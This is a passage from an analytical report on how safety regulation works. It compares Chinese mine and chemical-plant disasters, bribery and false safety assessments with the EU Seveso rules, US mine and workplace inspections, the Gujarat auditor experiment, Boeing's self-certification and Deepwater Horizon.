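None of these people had been convicted at the time of the announcements, which give few details. China Daily's *Shanxi mine safety official investigated over May 22 blast* (2026) reports that investigators suspect Geng of dereliction of duty and other illegal acts. Dereliction can mean taking money to ignore problems, or doing the job badly. China Daily's *Two officials under investigation after fatal North China coal mine explosion* (2026) reports that authorities suspect Hu Huisong and Yu of severe violations of law connected with the explosion.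 ABC News reports that the notice about Hu Haijun did not describe his alleged violations.

The bureau can't credibly claim it didn't know of the danger, because Liushenyu was on its own agency's list of hazardous mines. If the investigations do uncover bribery, they will also show a drawback of centralization that Jia and Nie's model leaves out. A corrupt county inspector endangers the mines of one county, whereas Hu Haijun's bureau oversaw a province with some 800,000 mine workers and more than a quarter of China's coal output.

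The authorities seem to have chosen the investigators with care. According to Global Times, the three county emergency officials face investigators from three other parts of the same city, which makes it less likely that friends will question them. Jia and Nie's comparison of native and outside vice-governors uses the same reasoning. The provincial supervisory commission is investigating the central inspectors Geng, Hu Huisong and Yu, but it isn't neutral, because provincial and county departments were responsible for the same mine and would benefit if the blame moved to Beijing's inspectors.

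### Punishment after the accident

Many officials can lose their posts or face discipline after an accident. After an explosion at a gold mine in Qixia, Shandong province, in January 2021, the authorities removed two top city officials within about a month, according to Caixin's *China’s Unfinished Fight for Mine Safety* (2021). In June 2025, an explosion at a fireworks factory in Linli county, Hunan province, killed nine people. An employee had loaded 500 kilograms of pyrotechnic pellets onto an electric tricycle, which overturned. The provincial report came out almost 16 months after the explosion. It held 32 public officials accountable for dereliction of duty, according to 蔺's *32 public officials punished over deadly fireworks blast in Hunan* (2026).

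The threat of such punishment may make mines safer. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-corruption, safety compliance and coal mine deaths*, used provincial data from 2004 to 2017 to study the anti-corruption campaign that President Xi Jinping launched in 2013. Coal-mine death rates fell significantly more in provinces that were more exposed to the campaign. Because the central government directed the campaign, the comparison is a reasonable test of central pressure on local officials. The data also run four years into the campaign, so the result is less likely to reflect only a brief scare. But the most exposed provinces may have had the most corruption, and so the most to gain. A coal slump in the same years also affected some provinces much more than others.

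Disciplining officials after an accident has a built-in weakness, because an official who tolerates a dangerous mine goes unpunished until an accident happens. In the worked example, nine years out of ten pass without one. The main argument for sending inspectors is that they can sometimes find the danger first.

### The spot checks of June 2026

On 10 June 2026 the Ministry of Emergency Management began a month of central workplace safety inspections, Liang reports. Twenty-four teams made unannounced checks across all the provinces. The office of the State Council's Work Safety Committee opened hotlines and online channels for tips about major hazards, undeclared accidents and corrupt regulators. These tips, including those about local inspectors, reach Beijing without passing through the county.

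However, a month-long campaign is too short to raise the official's expected loss by much. Suppose that in the worked example any accident during that month was certain to come to light, while the chance stayed at 50 per cent for the other eleven months. The average chance of detection over the year would rise from 50 to about 54 per cent, and the official's expected loss from 250,000 to about 271,000 yuan. That is still less than the 300,000 yuan gained by tolerating the danger, so the official would do best to have the mine follow the safety rules for a month and then carry on as before.

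Neither the 2023 campaign against hidden working faces nor a fine in 2025 ended the practice at the Liushenyu mine. A single mine doesn't establish how common the practice is, and other mines may have complied.

Permanent changes in authority don't expire after a month, and they have also worked against pollution. Chinese firms emitted less sulphur dioxide and soot relative to their size after reforms centralized environmental regulation, mainly because they cleaned more of their exhaust. But a permanent system needs permanent staff, and it still works only if local officials fear the inspectors' visits.

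All the investigations listed above began after the explosion. The campaign would have a stronger effect on the official in the example if Beijing also punished officials for hazards that had not yet killed anyone. Suppose that exposure of a hidden working face led to a demotion that cost the official 1 million yuan. A chance of exposure of just over one in twenty each year, added to the existing risk of an accident, would then be enough to make the bribe not worth taking.

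## Approvals and paid safety assessors in the chemical industry

In the chemical industry, officials often depend on third-party assessors, outside firms that certify sites as safe, to find hazards before they kill anyone. China, like most industrial countries, requires approvals before a company builds or opens a hazardous site, and officials rely on the assessor's report when they grant them. The company seeking approval usually chooses and pays the assessor.

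### The approvals a site needs

*天津港“8·12”瑞海公司危险品仓库特别重大火灾爆炸事故调查报告* (2016), the State Council's inquiry into the 2015 explosions at Tianjin port, sets out the approvals required for a warehouse there. A company that wanted to store dangerous goods had to register the project and obtain a planning permit that fitted the city's zoning. It then needed approval of its fire protection, environmental impact and safety assessment, followed by a construction permit. The port regulator could issue an operating licence only after officials had checked the finished site, and each place where workers would handle dangerous goods needed a separate certificate. Inspectors were supposed to visit after that.

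In a safety assessment, the assessor lists the substances and quantities the company plans to hold, works out what a fire or leak would do, and compares the distances to other buildings with the legal minimum. Officials rarely repeat this work. If the assessor leaves out a substance, planners may allow homes too close to the site, the fire brigade will prepare for the wrong kind of fire, and inspectors will check the site against the same incomplete list.

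### Why death ceilings work badly for chemicals

Deaths in China's chemical industry fell in 2007 and then levelled off, while coal mining, which had the same kind of death ceiling, kept improving. One likely reason is that chemical disasters are rare and very large. Suppose a carelessly run province has a 5 per cent chance of a major explosion each year, and a carefully run one has half that. Over a five-year term, the careless governor has a 77 per cent chance of seeing no explosion and the careful one has an 88 per cent chance. Both will probably leave office with clean records, so Beijing can't use the death count to decide which of them to promote. People used to die in Chinese coal mines every day, so a governor who made the mines safer could expect the total to fall within a year or two.

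Chemical hazards also vary by product. One type of sensor can detect methane in a coal mine, but no single instrument can detect all the hazards in a chemical plant. The Tianjin fire began in nitrocellulose, a cotton-like material that becomes dangerous when it dries out. In April 2025 an explosion killed three people at a plant in Juye county, Shandong, after stainless-steel tools struck barium azide, which friction can detonate (Zhao, 2025, *Investigation finds barium azide friction caused chemical blast in Shandong*). An inspector who knew one of these substances well might not recognize the danger of the other.

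Stored chemicals are also easy to misdeclare. An operator can change a warehouse's contents in an afternoon, while a crew needs weeks to dig a hidden coal face. Nobody can tell from the outside what a shipping container holds.

### Tianjin, 2015

The fire at the warehouse of Ruihai International Logistics, a private company, started at 10.51 on the night of 12 August 2015. Firefighters based across the road arrived about five minutes later and asked the staff what was burning, but none of them knew. At 11.34 there was an explosion, and half a minute later a second one with the force of about 430 tonnes of TNT. The disaster killed 165 people, 99 of them firefighters, and left eight missing.

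The State Council's investigators worked out that the site had held 11,384 tonnes of dangerous goods of 111 kinds. These included 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, which port rules banned from the site, and 680 tonnes of sodium cyanide, more than 40 times the designed maximum. Ruihai had approval to handle about 50,000 tonnes of dangerous goods a year, but in 2015 it was handling about 60,000 tonnes a month.

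The city had zoned the land for logistics and ordinary warehouses. To get around this, a construction subsidiary of the port group changed "dangerous goods store" to "warehouse" in Ruihai's application for planning permission, but left the original label on the attached site plan. The port group's planning department noticed the mismatch but still recommended approval.

Ruihai started building its yard in March 2013 without any of the approvals it needed, and applied for them in August, when the yard was almost finished. It began handling dangerous goods that May but did not receive a full licence until 23 June 2015, seven weeks before the fire. In between it worked on temporary permissions, except for 11 months when it had none. Yu Xuewei, one of the two men who controlled the company, had won over two port officials with money, shopping cards, golf and dinners. One of them issued Ruihai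 five permissions of a kind that no other company ever received. The other controller's father had been chief of the port police. The neighbours had little chance of finding out, because the port regulator never published the permissions, although the rules required it to.

The experts hired for the project, the safety assessment company Zhongbin Haisheng and the Tianjin chemical design institute, should have stopped it, but they produced reports and designs that broke the standards and did not match the facts. A review centre passed these documents, and the port regulator accepted them without a proper check.

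Prosecutors and police took criminal measures against 49 people, of whom 25 were officials, 13 worked for Ruihai and 11 worked for the assessors and other technical firms, according to Xinhua's *Report on the Special Major Fire and Explosion Accident*. The investigators also recommended revoking the assessors' licences and imposing Party or administrative discipline on 74 people, five of them of provincial or ministerial rank. In November 2016 courts convicted 49 people and gave Yu a suspended death sentence.

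### Xiangshui, 2019

On 21 March 2019 an explosion at the Tianjiayi chemical plant in Xiangshui county, Jiangsu province, killed 78 people and severely injured 76. The State Council's investigators blamed nitrified waste, a by-product that heats up as it decomposes. Xinhua's *Cause of deadly chemical plant blast in East China revealed* (2019) reports that the company had illegally stored the waste for a long time before it ignited by itself.

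Tianjiayi had hidden the waste from regulators. The investigators found that the environmental and safety assessors it hired had issued false reports that misled the authorities about the danger. They also faulted local governments for failing to punish violations. In 2020 courts in Yancheng jailed 53 people, including company executives and officials, in 22 criminal cases, according to The Standard's *Jiangsu Tianjiayi Chemical execs Jiangsu officials among 53 jailed for deadly blast*.

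Waste is easily overlooked in a system built around products. A licence lists what a plant makes and buys, and a safety inspector working from it may regard a shed of residue as the environmental bureau's responsibility. The environmental bureau is concerned mainly with pollution and may not check whether the residue can explode.

### Gaomi, 2025

An explosion at the Shandong Youdao Chemical plant in Gaomi killed 12 people and injured 19 on 27 May 2025. The central government's Work Safety Committee took over supervision of the investigation the next day (Zhao 2025, *State Council oversees deadly Shandong chemical blast probe*). The findings came out ten months later. JOIFF, an association of industrial fire and rescue services, lists them in its summary, *CHINA*, as faults in technical design and operation, low-quality raw materials that the plant was not authorised to use, and illegal construction.

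The change of raw materials shows why an approval can go out of date, since officials approve a process with particular ingredients, and a purer or dirtier version of the same chemical may react differently. JOIFF doesn't list a hired assessor among the causes, but it does list superficial or ineffective hazard inspections. Regulators had cited the plant twice for safety problems in 2024. That September they praised it for dealing with more than 800 potential hazards in a Party-led initiative, according to International Business Times' *Massive China Chemical Plant Explosion Happened 2 Weeks After Chemical Safety Workshop*. Judging a plant by how many hazards it corrects rewards it for finding many small ones, even if it misses a serious one such as a change of raw materials.

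Investigators recommended that ten people, including the general manager, be criminally investigated and that 49 others be disciplined. Some of the 49 worked for the city's own chemical-industry development centre, whose job was to help the industry grow. The authorities had already punished local leaders elsewhere for similar failures. After an explosion at a chemical company in Panjin, Liaoning province, killed 13 people in January 2023, they punished 48 officials, including the city's Party chief and mayor (Zou, 2024, *Panjin officials punished after chemical plant explosion*).

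### False assessments since Tianjin

False assessments continued despite prison sentences and lost licences. *湖南临澧“6·16”较大爆炸事故调查报告公布* (谢, 2026) reports that before the Linli fireworks explosion of June 2025, the assessor had issued a false safety report on the factory, which overloaded its workshops and subcontracted its production lines. Six months later, a fire killed 12 people in a building in Shantou, Guangdong province, where a hardware shop kept lithium batteries, butane canisters and spray paint. Xinhua's *South China's Guangdong unveils investigation report on fire accident* (2026) reports that the firm hired to assess fire hazards had produced a "seriously distorted report", and that the authorities had referred the firm for prosecution.

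All these cases were discovered because people died, so they can't show what share of assessments are false. The fake instrument reports in Liupanshui, which went unnoticed for three years, suggest that fraud can be routine where nobody has yet been hurt.

China has responded mainly with heavier punishment. Since March 2021, an assessor who knowingly certifies a dangerous project can go to prison for five to ten years if the consequences are especially grave. But this threat, like punishing officials after an accident, is weak because most false reports are never followed by an explosion. The company also still pays the assessor for every favourable report.

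### Closures, relocations and the new law

The government also moved or closed plants after each disaster. Within weeks of the Tianjin explosions, local governments had submitted plans to relocate plants, and Beijing was considering moving about 1,000 facilities away from population centres, according to Scientific American's *Chemical Plant Disasters Prompt Factory Relocations*. In 2017 the State Council ordered hazardous producers to leave densely populated urban areas, the smaller and riskier ones by the end of 2020 and the others by 2025. After the Xiangshui explosion, Jiangsu decided to close the whole industrial park where the plant stood. The State Council announced a nationwide inspection of dangerous chemicals in November 2019, according to China Daily's *Producers of chemicals to face inspection* (2019).

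Relocating chemical plants protects neighbours more than workers. It can keep most of the harm on site in a disaster like Tianjin's, which damaged 304 buildings, but the relocated plant still runs the same reactions. The Xiangshui plant that exploded was already in a chemical park. Moving plants into a park also puts them close together, so a fire in one may spread to the next.

There is little data on results. The Ministry of Emergency Management counted 219 chemical accidents and 266 deaths in 2017, and 122 accidents and 150 deaths in 2021, so both fell by about 44 per cent. No one knows how much of this came from closures, because inspections increased in the same period and the pandemic disrupted production. A single disaster can also distort the annual death total. Accidents fell from 176 in 2018 to 164 in 2019, but deaths rose from 223 to 274 because of the Xiangshui explosion. Without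 it, deaths would have fallen to 196.

On 27 December 2025 the national legislature adopted a Hazardous Chemicals Safety Law, which took effect in May 2026. State Council regulations had previously governed the field. The law has chapters on siting, storage, transport, registration and liability. Article 4 applies an existing rule to chemicals, requiring a department that runs an industry to look after its safety too. That should make it harder for a development office to treat safety as another department's job. However, the law leaves the disposal of discarded chemicals to environmental legislation, so the divided responsibility that Tianjiayi exploited survives at least in part.

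### Changing who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a different remedy. Plants there with a high potential to pollute must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

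The economists assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Technicians then made unannounced visits to some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors with accurate readings earned more. The other plants continued as before.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59 per cent. The false readings clustered just below the limit, as provincial death totals had clustered just below their ceilings. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Auditors who worked for both groups of plants reported more honestly where the plant was not paying them, so the cause was the payment rather than a shortage of honest auditors.

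The plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator seldom punished small violations. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a related trial by the same economists, in which the regulator roughly doubled its inspections at randomly chosen plants. Average emissions there hardly changed, so the extra inspections reduced pollution less than better information did.

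The audit trial changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, the common pool or the repeat measurements mattered most. It also concerned pollution, which a technician can measure again a few days later, whereas a judgement that an explosion is unlikely can't be checked that way. But much of what went wrong at Tianjin involved plain facts, such as the zoning of the land or the tonnage in the yard, which an assessor not hired by Ruihai could have checked. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

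### Europe's Seveso rules

The European Union and the United States let operators write their own safety assessments, and neither usually relies on a hired firm to certify them.

| | Who assesses the risk | Who pays | Who checks | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Assessor hired by the operator | Operator | Mostly local regulators | Inquiry reports after serious accidents |
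| European Union | Operator | Operator | National or regional authority | Main hazards, date of last inspection, accident summaries |
| United States | Operator | Operator | Federal or state regulator, at a minority of sites each year | Limited risk plans, accident investigations |

The European rules take their name from Seveso, an Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. The current directive dates from 2012 and covers roughly 12,000 sites, in two tiers according to how much dangerous material they hold. Every operator must tell the authority what it stores and write a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier site must also submit a safety report that describes what could go wrong and shows that its precautions are adequate. The authority must examine the report and stop the site from operating if the precautions are seriously deficient. It must also inspect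 upper-tier sites every year and others every three years, unless it has an inspection plan based on each site's risk.

Under this arrangement, the operator argues its case without claiming to be independent, and a public engineer decides whether to believe it. This requires authorities with enough engineers, and it can still fail when the operator overlooks something. In 2001 ammonium nitrate exploded at the AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse, a Seveso site, and killed 31 people. The material was off-specification product awaiting recycling, and the plant's safety studies had not considered that it might explode. Like the waste at Xiangshui, it attracted less attention than the goods for sale. The EU tightened its rules on ammonium nitrate in 2003. France passed a law the same year that let the state buy out homes near dangerous plants. Some residents were moved as a result, whereas China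 moved the factories.

### The American rules and the Chemical Safety Board

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a risk management programme for about 12,000 sites that hold large amounts of listed toxic or flammable substances. Each operator estimates its worst possible release, records its accidents over the past five years and files a plan, which it must update at least every five years. It also audits its compliance every three years and can use its own staff to do so.

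The programme covers only the substances on its list. In April 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded during a fire at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, and killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. The company had filed a plan for its ammonia but did not need one for the ammonium nitrate, which is still not on the list. As at Tianjin, the firefighters did not understand the hazard they faced.

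The EPA has repeatedly changed its rules on outside auditors. In 2017 it adopted a rule that required a third-party audit after an accident. It withdrew that requirement in 2019 and brought back a version in 2024, with a deadline of May 2027. In 2025 it announced that it would reconsider the 2024 rule, and in early 2026 it proposed a looser one. Even under the 2024 rule, the operator hired and paid the auditor, subject to rules on independence, a weakness that the Gujarat trial removed. In 2025 the EPA also took down a public online tool for looking up sites' risk plans.

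Accidents in the programme fell from about 150 a year between 2004 and 2013 (1,517 in total) to about 98 a year between 2016 and 2020 (488 in total), according to the EPA. European authorities report roughly 30 major accidents a year from a similar number of sites. The two counts are not directly comparable, because a single injury can put an accident into the American count, while the European one generally requires a death, several people in hospital or heavy damage. Chinese totals include small accidents at plants of every kind, so they are not comparable with either.

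The Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates the worst chemical accidents in the United States. It has a few dozen staff and cannot issue fines or rules. The law bars the use of its published findings in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight them. A Chinese inquiry, by contrast, ends with a list of people to punish, so a witness who might be on it has good reason to keep quiet.

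In its budget request for the 2026 fiscal year, the White House proposed closing the board, which costs about $14 million a year, arguing that it duplicates the work of the EPA and the workplace-safety regulator. Congress kept it funded. Those two agencies look mainly for violations, while the board can also investigate an accident at a plant that broke no rule. The West store, for example, broke no rule by leaving ammonium nitrate out of its plan.

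## Inspection, liability and publicity in market-led industries

American regulators visit only a minority of hazardous chemical sites each year, but federal law requires them to inspect every working mine at least twice a year. Mining is therefore close to the strongest form of a market-led safety regime. Most American mines are private, and no official's career depends on keeping deaths below a set limit. Instead, operators face inspections, fines and orders to stop work, as well as compensation costs, pressure from unions and bad publicity.

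### Federal inspectors and the power to withdraw miners

In 1968 an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. Congress passed a federal coal-mine safety law the next year (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026, *Who Pays the Price?*). In 1977 Congress set up the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which hires and pays its own inspectors. China's national agency does the same for its central inspectors.

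Inspectors must examine every underground mine in full four times a year and every surface mine twice. Mines that release a lot of methane also get a spot inspection every five days. Inspectors may enter at any time, and warning a mine that they are coming is illegal. At a large mine, one quarterly inspection can last the whole three months, according to *Upper Big Branch* (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011), the findings of a panel that West Virginia's governor appointed.

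MSHA's inspectors have a heavy workload. The agency's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* lists 1,213 enforcement staff to carry out about 20,000 regular inspections a year at about 950 active coal mines and 11,800 other mines. About 670 of the staff cover coal, or seven for every ten coal mines. China had about five central coal inspectors for every ten coal mines in 2019, and its mines are larger and mostly underground.

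An inspector who finds a violation writes a citation, which carries a fine and a deadline for fixing the hazard. If the operator misses the deadline or repeats a serious violation, the inspector can order miners out of the affected area until it is safe. The order stops production immediately, so it usually costs the operator more than the fine. The inspector can issue it without a local government's consent, which a Chinese regulator needs to close a mine permanently.

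MSHA has two stronger powers for the worst operators. It can declare a "pattern of violations" at a mine that inspectors keep citing for hazards likely to cause serious injury. If inspectors find another violation of that kind within 90 days, they order miners out of the affected area. Since 2006, MSHA has also been able to fine an operator up to $220,000 for a "flagrant" violation, which means repeatedly failing to fix a known hazard that could kill.

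### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine owned by Massey Energy, in the country's worst coal disaster in 40 years. MSHA's investigators concluded that the coal-cutting machine, which had worn bits and seven missing water sprays, struck sandstone and ignited a small amount of methane. About two minutes later the flame reached a larger pocket of gas and set off an explosion. Mines spread crushed rock over coal dust to stop it burning, but Massey had spread far too little. The blast ran through dust that had built up for weeks and killed men about 5,000 feet away.

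Massey had hidden many of the hazards. Its staff kept the legally required examination book, which inspectors and miners could read, and a second set of production and maintenance records for internal use. They recorded some hazards only in the second set, including the practice of removing water sprays from the cutting machine. Keeping two sets of records is legal, as MSHA's coal administrator explained in Safety+Health's *MSHA: UBB had two sets of books*, but leaving hazards out of the official one is not. The Liushenyu mine used its two sets of drawings in much the same way.

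Massey also broke the ban on advance notice of inspections. When inspectors reached the gate, staff on the surface warned the crews underground, who fixed or hid violations before the inspectors got to them. Managers even redirected air to the areas inspectors planned to visit. An audit after the explosion found that the mine had twice as many accidents in 2009 as it had reported. Warning crews remained common enough after the disaster that in March 2012 the Labor Department called the practice "still a serious problem", in a release included in a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record.

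Miners knew about the hazards and could have used an anonymous federal hotline, but for about four years nobody complained to MSHA about conditions underground. When one foreman stopped production to fix the ventilation, a witness heard the subsidiary's president threaten to take the crew outside and "get rid of every one of you".

McAteer and colleagues report that inspectors nevertheless spent 1,854 hours at the mine in 2009, an average of five hours a day, and wrote 515 citations and orders. Forty-eight of these orders withdrew miners. The fines proposed for 2009 and early 2010 totaled nearly $1.1 million, or roughly $2,000 per violation, while Massey's 2009 sales were about $2.7 billion.

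MSHA held back its stronger powers, and first declared a pattern of violations at a mine a year after the explosion. In December 2007 it had sent warning letters about possible patterns to 20 operators, four of them for Massey mines, but it dropped each warning once the mine's violation rate fell. Until 2013 operators could also delay a finding by appealing, because MSHA counted only violations that had survived any appeal. Massey's vice-president for safety reportedly told staff not to worry about one citation because "we'll litigate it away".

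Inspectors cited the Upper Big Branch mine dozens of times in its last year for breaking ventilation rules but never classified a violation there as flagrant. After the explosion, MSHA found nine flagrant violations that had contributed to it. MSHA's technical experts had also recommended special precautions after methane burst from the mine floor in 2003 and 2004, but the district office did not make Massey adopt them.

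The governor's panel blamed the company first, but also MSHA and the state regulator. The district's inspectors averaged three years' experience, and one long-serving official told the panel that Massey trained the agency's inspectors better than the agency did. The panel did not attribute the inspectors' failure to bribes. Jia and Nie's work on Chinese mines suggests that inspectors without local ties are less likely to collude. Upper Big Branch had such inspectors on site almost every day, but they issued hundreds of small penalties when a large one was needed.

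A federal court later convicted the mine's security chief of lying to investigators about the warnings. Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey, agreed in 2011 to pay $209 million. In 2016 a judge sentenced Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, to a year in prison, the maximum, for conspiring to break safety rules.

### Whether inspections prevent injuries

One disaster can't show the average effect of inspections. A simple comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces is also misleading, because inspectors often visit just after somebody has been hurt, when injury rates are high and tend to fall even without an inspection.

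Data from California avoid this problem because the state's workplace-safety agency randomly chose some sites in dangerous industries to inspect between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 similar firms. The inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries afterwards and 26 per cent lower compensation costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, and the inspected firms did not lose jobs or sales.

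The agency chose sites to inspect at random, but the comparison firms were not chosen that way. Levine and colleagues did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its sites, so they matched firms to the inspected ones by industry, region and size. Some of these firms may have been on the agency's list but not been inspected. For this reason the Department of Labor rates the evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

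The same three economists later studied a lottery that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to choose workplaces for inspection from 2001 to 2010. OSHA regulates most American workplaces other than mines, and the lottery covered 13,251 of the most dangerous ones outside construction. The research funder Arnold Ventures reports in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* that sites chosen for inspection had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over four years than sites not chosen. Among sites that inspectors visited, the drop was 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries per visit. Chance alone would produce such a result about 7 per cent of the time.

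The federal estimate is less than half the Californian one, but it is probably too low. Over the next three years, inspectors also visited 24 per cent of the sites that had not won the lottery, which narrowed the gap between the groups. The federal data also came from employers' own injury records, which often become more complete after an inspection. Levine and colleagues avoided this problem in California by using insurance claims. A visit cost OSHA about $3,400, so even at the lower estimate, each serious injury avoided cost a little over $4,000.

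Employers' records miss many injuries. Paul Leigh, James Marcin and Ted Miller estimated in 2004 that official figures left out between 33 and 69 per cent of all non-fatal work injuries in the United States. The range is wide because it depends on assumptions about how much employers hide. The estimate also includes injuries to people, such as the self-employed, whom the government's survey was never meant to cover. But there is more direct evidence that employers under-report. Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled after OSHA fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s.

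### Compensation and the disease that comes later

American employers pay for most workplace injuries through workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that covers treatment and part of lost wages whoever was at fault. In return, workers usually give up the right to sue their employer. Insurers charge larger firms more if their workers make more claims, so a dangerous firm pays for some of the harm it causes.

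In the Californian sample, workers' compensation cost an average firm of 34 workers about $25,000 a year. A 26 per cent cut would save it about $6,600 a year, or $33,000 over five years. Levine puts the total saving to employers and insurers at $98,000 to $197,000 by including costs such as lost production. The estimates of those extra costs come from a survey of business executives, so they are less certain than the insurance savings.

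Compensation costs seem to be a weak pressure by themselves. The firms waited for an inspector before improving, even though safer work appears to save this much money. The owner of a small firm may see a serious injury only every few years, and may never connect the premium with a missing machine guard.

They are weaker still for diseases that develop slowly. Black lung, or pneumoconiosis in coal miners, affected about 30 per cent of long-serving miners when the 1969 law passed and about 5 per cent by the late 1990s. It has since become more common again. Perkins and colleagues, who write for miners' advocacy groups, cite government research published in August 2026 in which 32.5 per cent of long-serving miners in Central Appalachia had it. The main cause is silica dust, which miners breathe when they cut through rock to reach thin seams.

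By the time a miner falls ill, the company that exposed him may be bankrupt. Some coal companies insure themselves against claims from sick miners, and if those companies fail, a federal fund has to pay. A 2024 rule tightened the conditions for self-insurance, but the Trump administration has not enforced it and is rolling it back.

### Unions

Federal law lets any miner report a hazard or refuse dangerous work. A union makes it safer to use these rights, because the company can't easily single out one person. During the 2013 government shutdown, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) sent home nearly 1,400 of its 2,355 employees. Miners at union mines could still demand repairs and stop work if management refused, according to Insurance Journal's *Half of Mine Inspectors Furloughed Due to Federal Government Shutdown* (2013). Upper Big Branch had no union, and its miners were afraid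 to call a free hotline.

Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared union and non-union underground coal mines from 1993 to 2010. Union mines had 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries, such as broken bones, and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide partly because deaths are rare. Morantz adjusted for the mine's size, state, productivity and mining method, but miners may have been more likely to organise at companies that were already better run, which could explain some of the difference.

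Union mines also reported more injuries in total. Morantz attributes this to non-union mines leaving more minor injuries off the record, which fits both the undercount and the false accident figures at Upper Big Branch. A regulator who ranked mines by total reported injuries would therefore have sent inspectors to the wrong ones. As Morantz notes, studies of the 1970s and 1980s found no safety benefit from unions, so the effect may depend on the period or the quality of the data.

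### Press releases about violations

In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release whenever it fined a workplace at least $40,000. It sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. The threshold made it possible to compare workplaces near a company fined just over $40,000 with workplaces near one fined just under it, using a regression discontinuity design like the one used for China's air monitors.

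Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, found that compliance improved and injuries fell at workplaces near the publicized companies. Compliance at other facilities improved by 73 per cent, according to JLC's *Study: OSHA Violation Press Releases Increase Compliance*. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections, costing about $700,000 at $3,400 each, to achieve as much as one press release. The study's design would fail if inspectors trimmed fines to just under $40,000 to spare companies the publicity, much as Chinese provinces trimmed death counts to meet their ceilings.

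Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improve safety because they fear costly responses from workers rather than customers. Workers might quit, organise or demand higher pay. Johnson told the American Economic Association that the decline of unions and local newspapers could weaken the effect of the releases, though social media might take over part of the newspapers' role. Publicity also depends on inspection, because OSHA can publish only the violations that inspectors find.

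### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part, and the manufacturers' engineers know the designs better. The arrangement also had a good record, with no fatal crash on an American passenger airline in the nine years after February 2009.

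Boeing's 737 MAX included software that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing roughly quadrupled how far the software could move the tail at one time. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. Boeing staff also persuaded the FAA to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

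The people who checked the aircraft for the FAA worked for Boeing, which controlled their pay and careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, according to the House transport committee. The Gujarat trial removed the same kind of conflict of interest from pollution audits, but Boeing's was stronger because an outside auditor has other clients. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on the agency's behalf. The FAA had also taken over issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, but in September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again.

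Delegation saves public money but makes the regulator depend on the company for facts. MSHA had its own inspectors in Upper Big Branch, so it knew the ventilation was poor even though the official book left hazards out. The FAA engineers who might have objected to Boeing's change did not know there was anything to object to.

### The agency that sold the oil leases

Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service leased the American seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them, and also regulated the safety of their rigs. Fifteen days after the Upper Big Branch explosion, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for almost three months.

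A presidential commission concluded that revenue had become the agency's main concern. The agency brought in billions of dollars a year but had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf. It took less than two hours to approve a late and unusual change to BP's plan for sealing the well. A Chinese county that depends on coal taxes has the same conflict between revenue and safety. In this case the conflict arose in a national agency, so paying inspectors from the capital does not remove it if the national government also wants the revenue.

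The Interior Department then split the agency into separate offices for revenue, leasing and safety. Britain had made a similar change after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. It moved offshore safety away from the department that promoted oil production and required each operator to submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a particular installation is safe where it operates. McAteer and colleagues recommend considering safety cases for mines. A safety case makes the operator explain why the whole site is safe, whereas a citation deals with one hazard at a time.

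BP had less warning of its liability than the final bill suggests. The Deepwater Horizon accident cost the company about $65 billion, but the law at the time capped an offshore operator's ordinary damages at $75 million, excluding clean-up costs, unless the operator had been grossly negligent or broken federal safety rules. A driller who relied on the cap would have greatly underestimated the cost of a blowout.

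### American enforcement in 2025 and 2026

MSHA has been shrinking for years, through administrations of both parties. Its funding has barely risen in cash terms while pay and other costs have grown:

| Fiscal year | Funding (million dollars) | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 374 | 2,152 |
| 2021 | 380 | 1,707 |
| 2024 | 388 | 1,729 |
| 2026 | 388 | 1,635 |
| 2027, requested | 348 | 1,590 |

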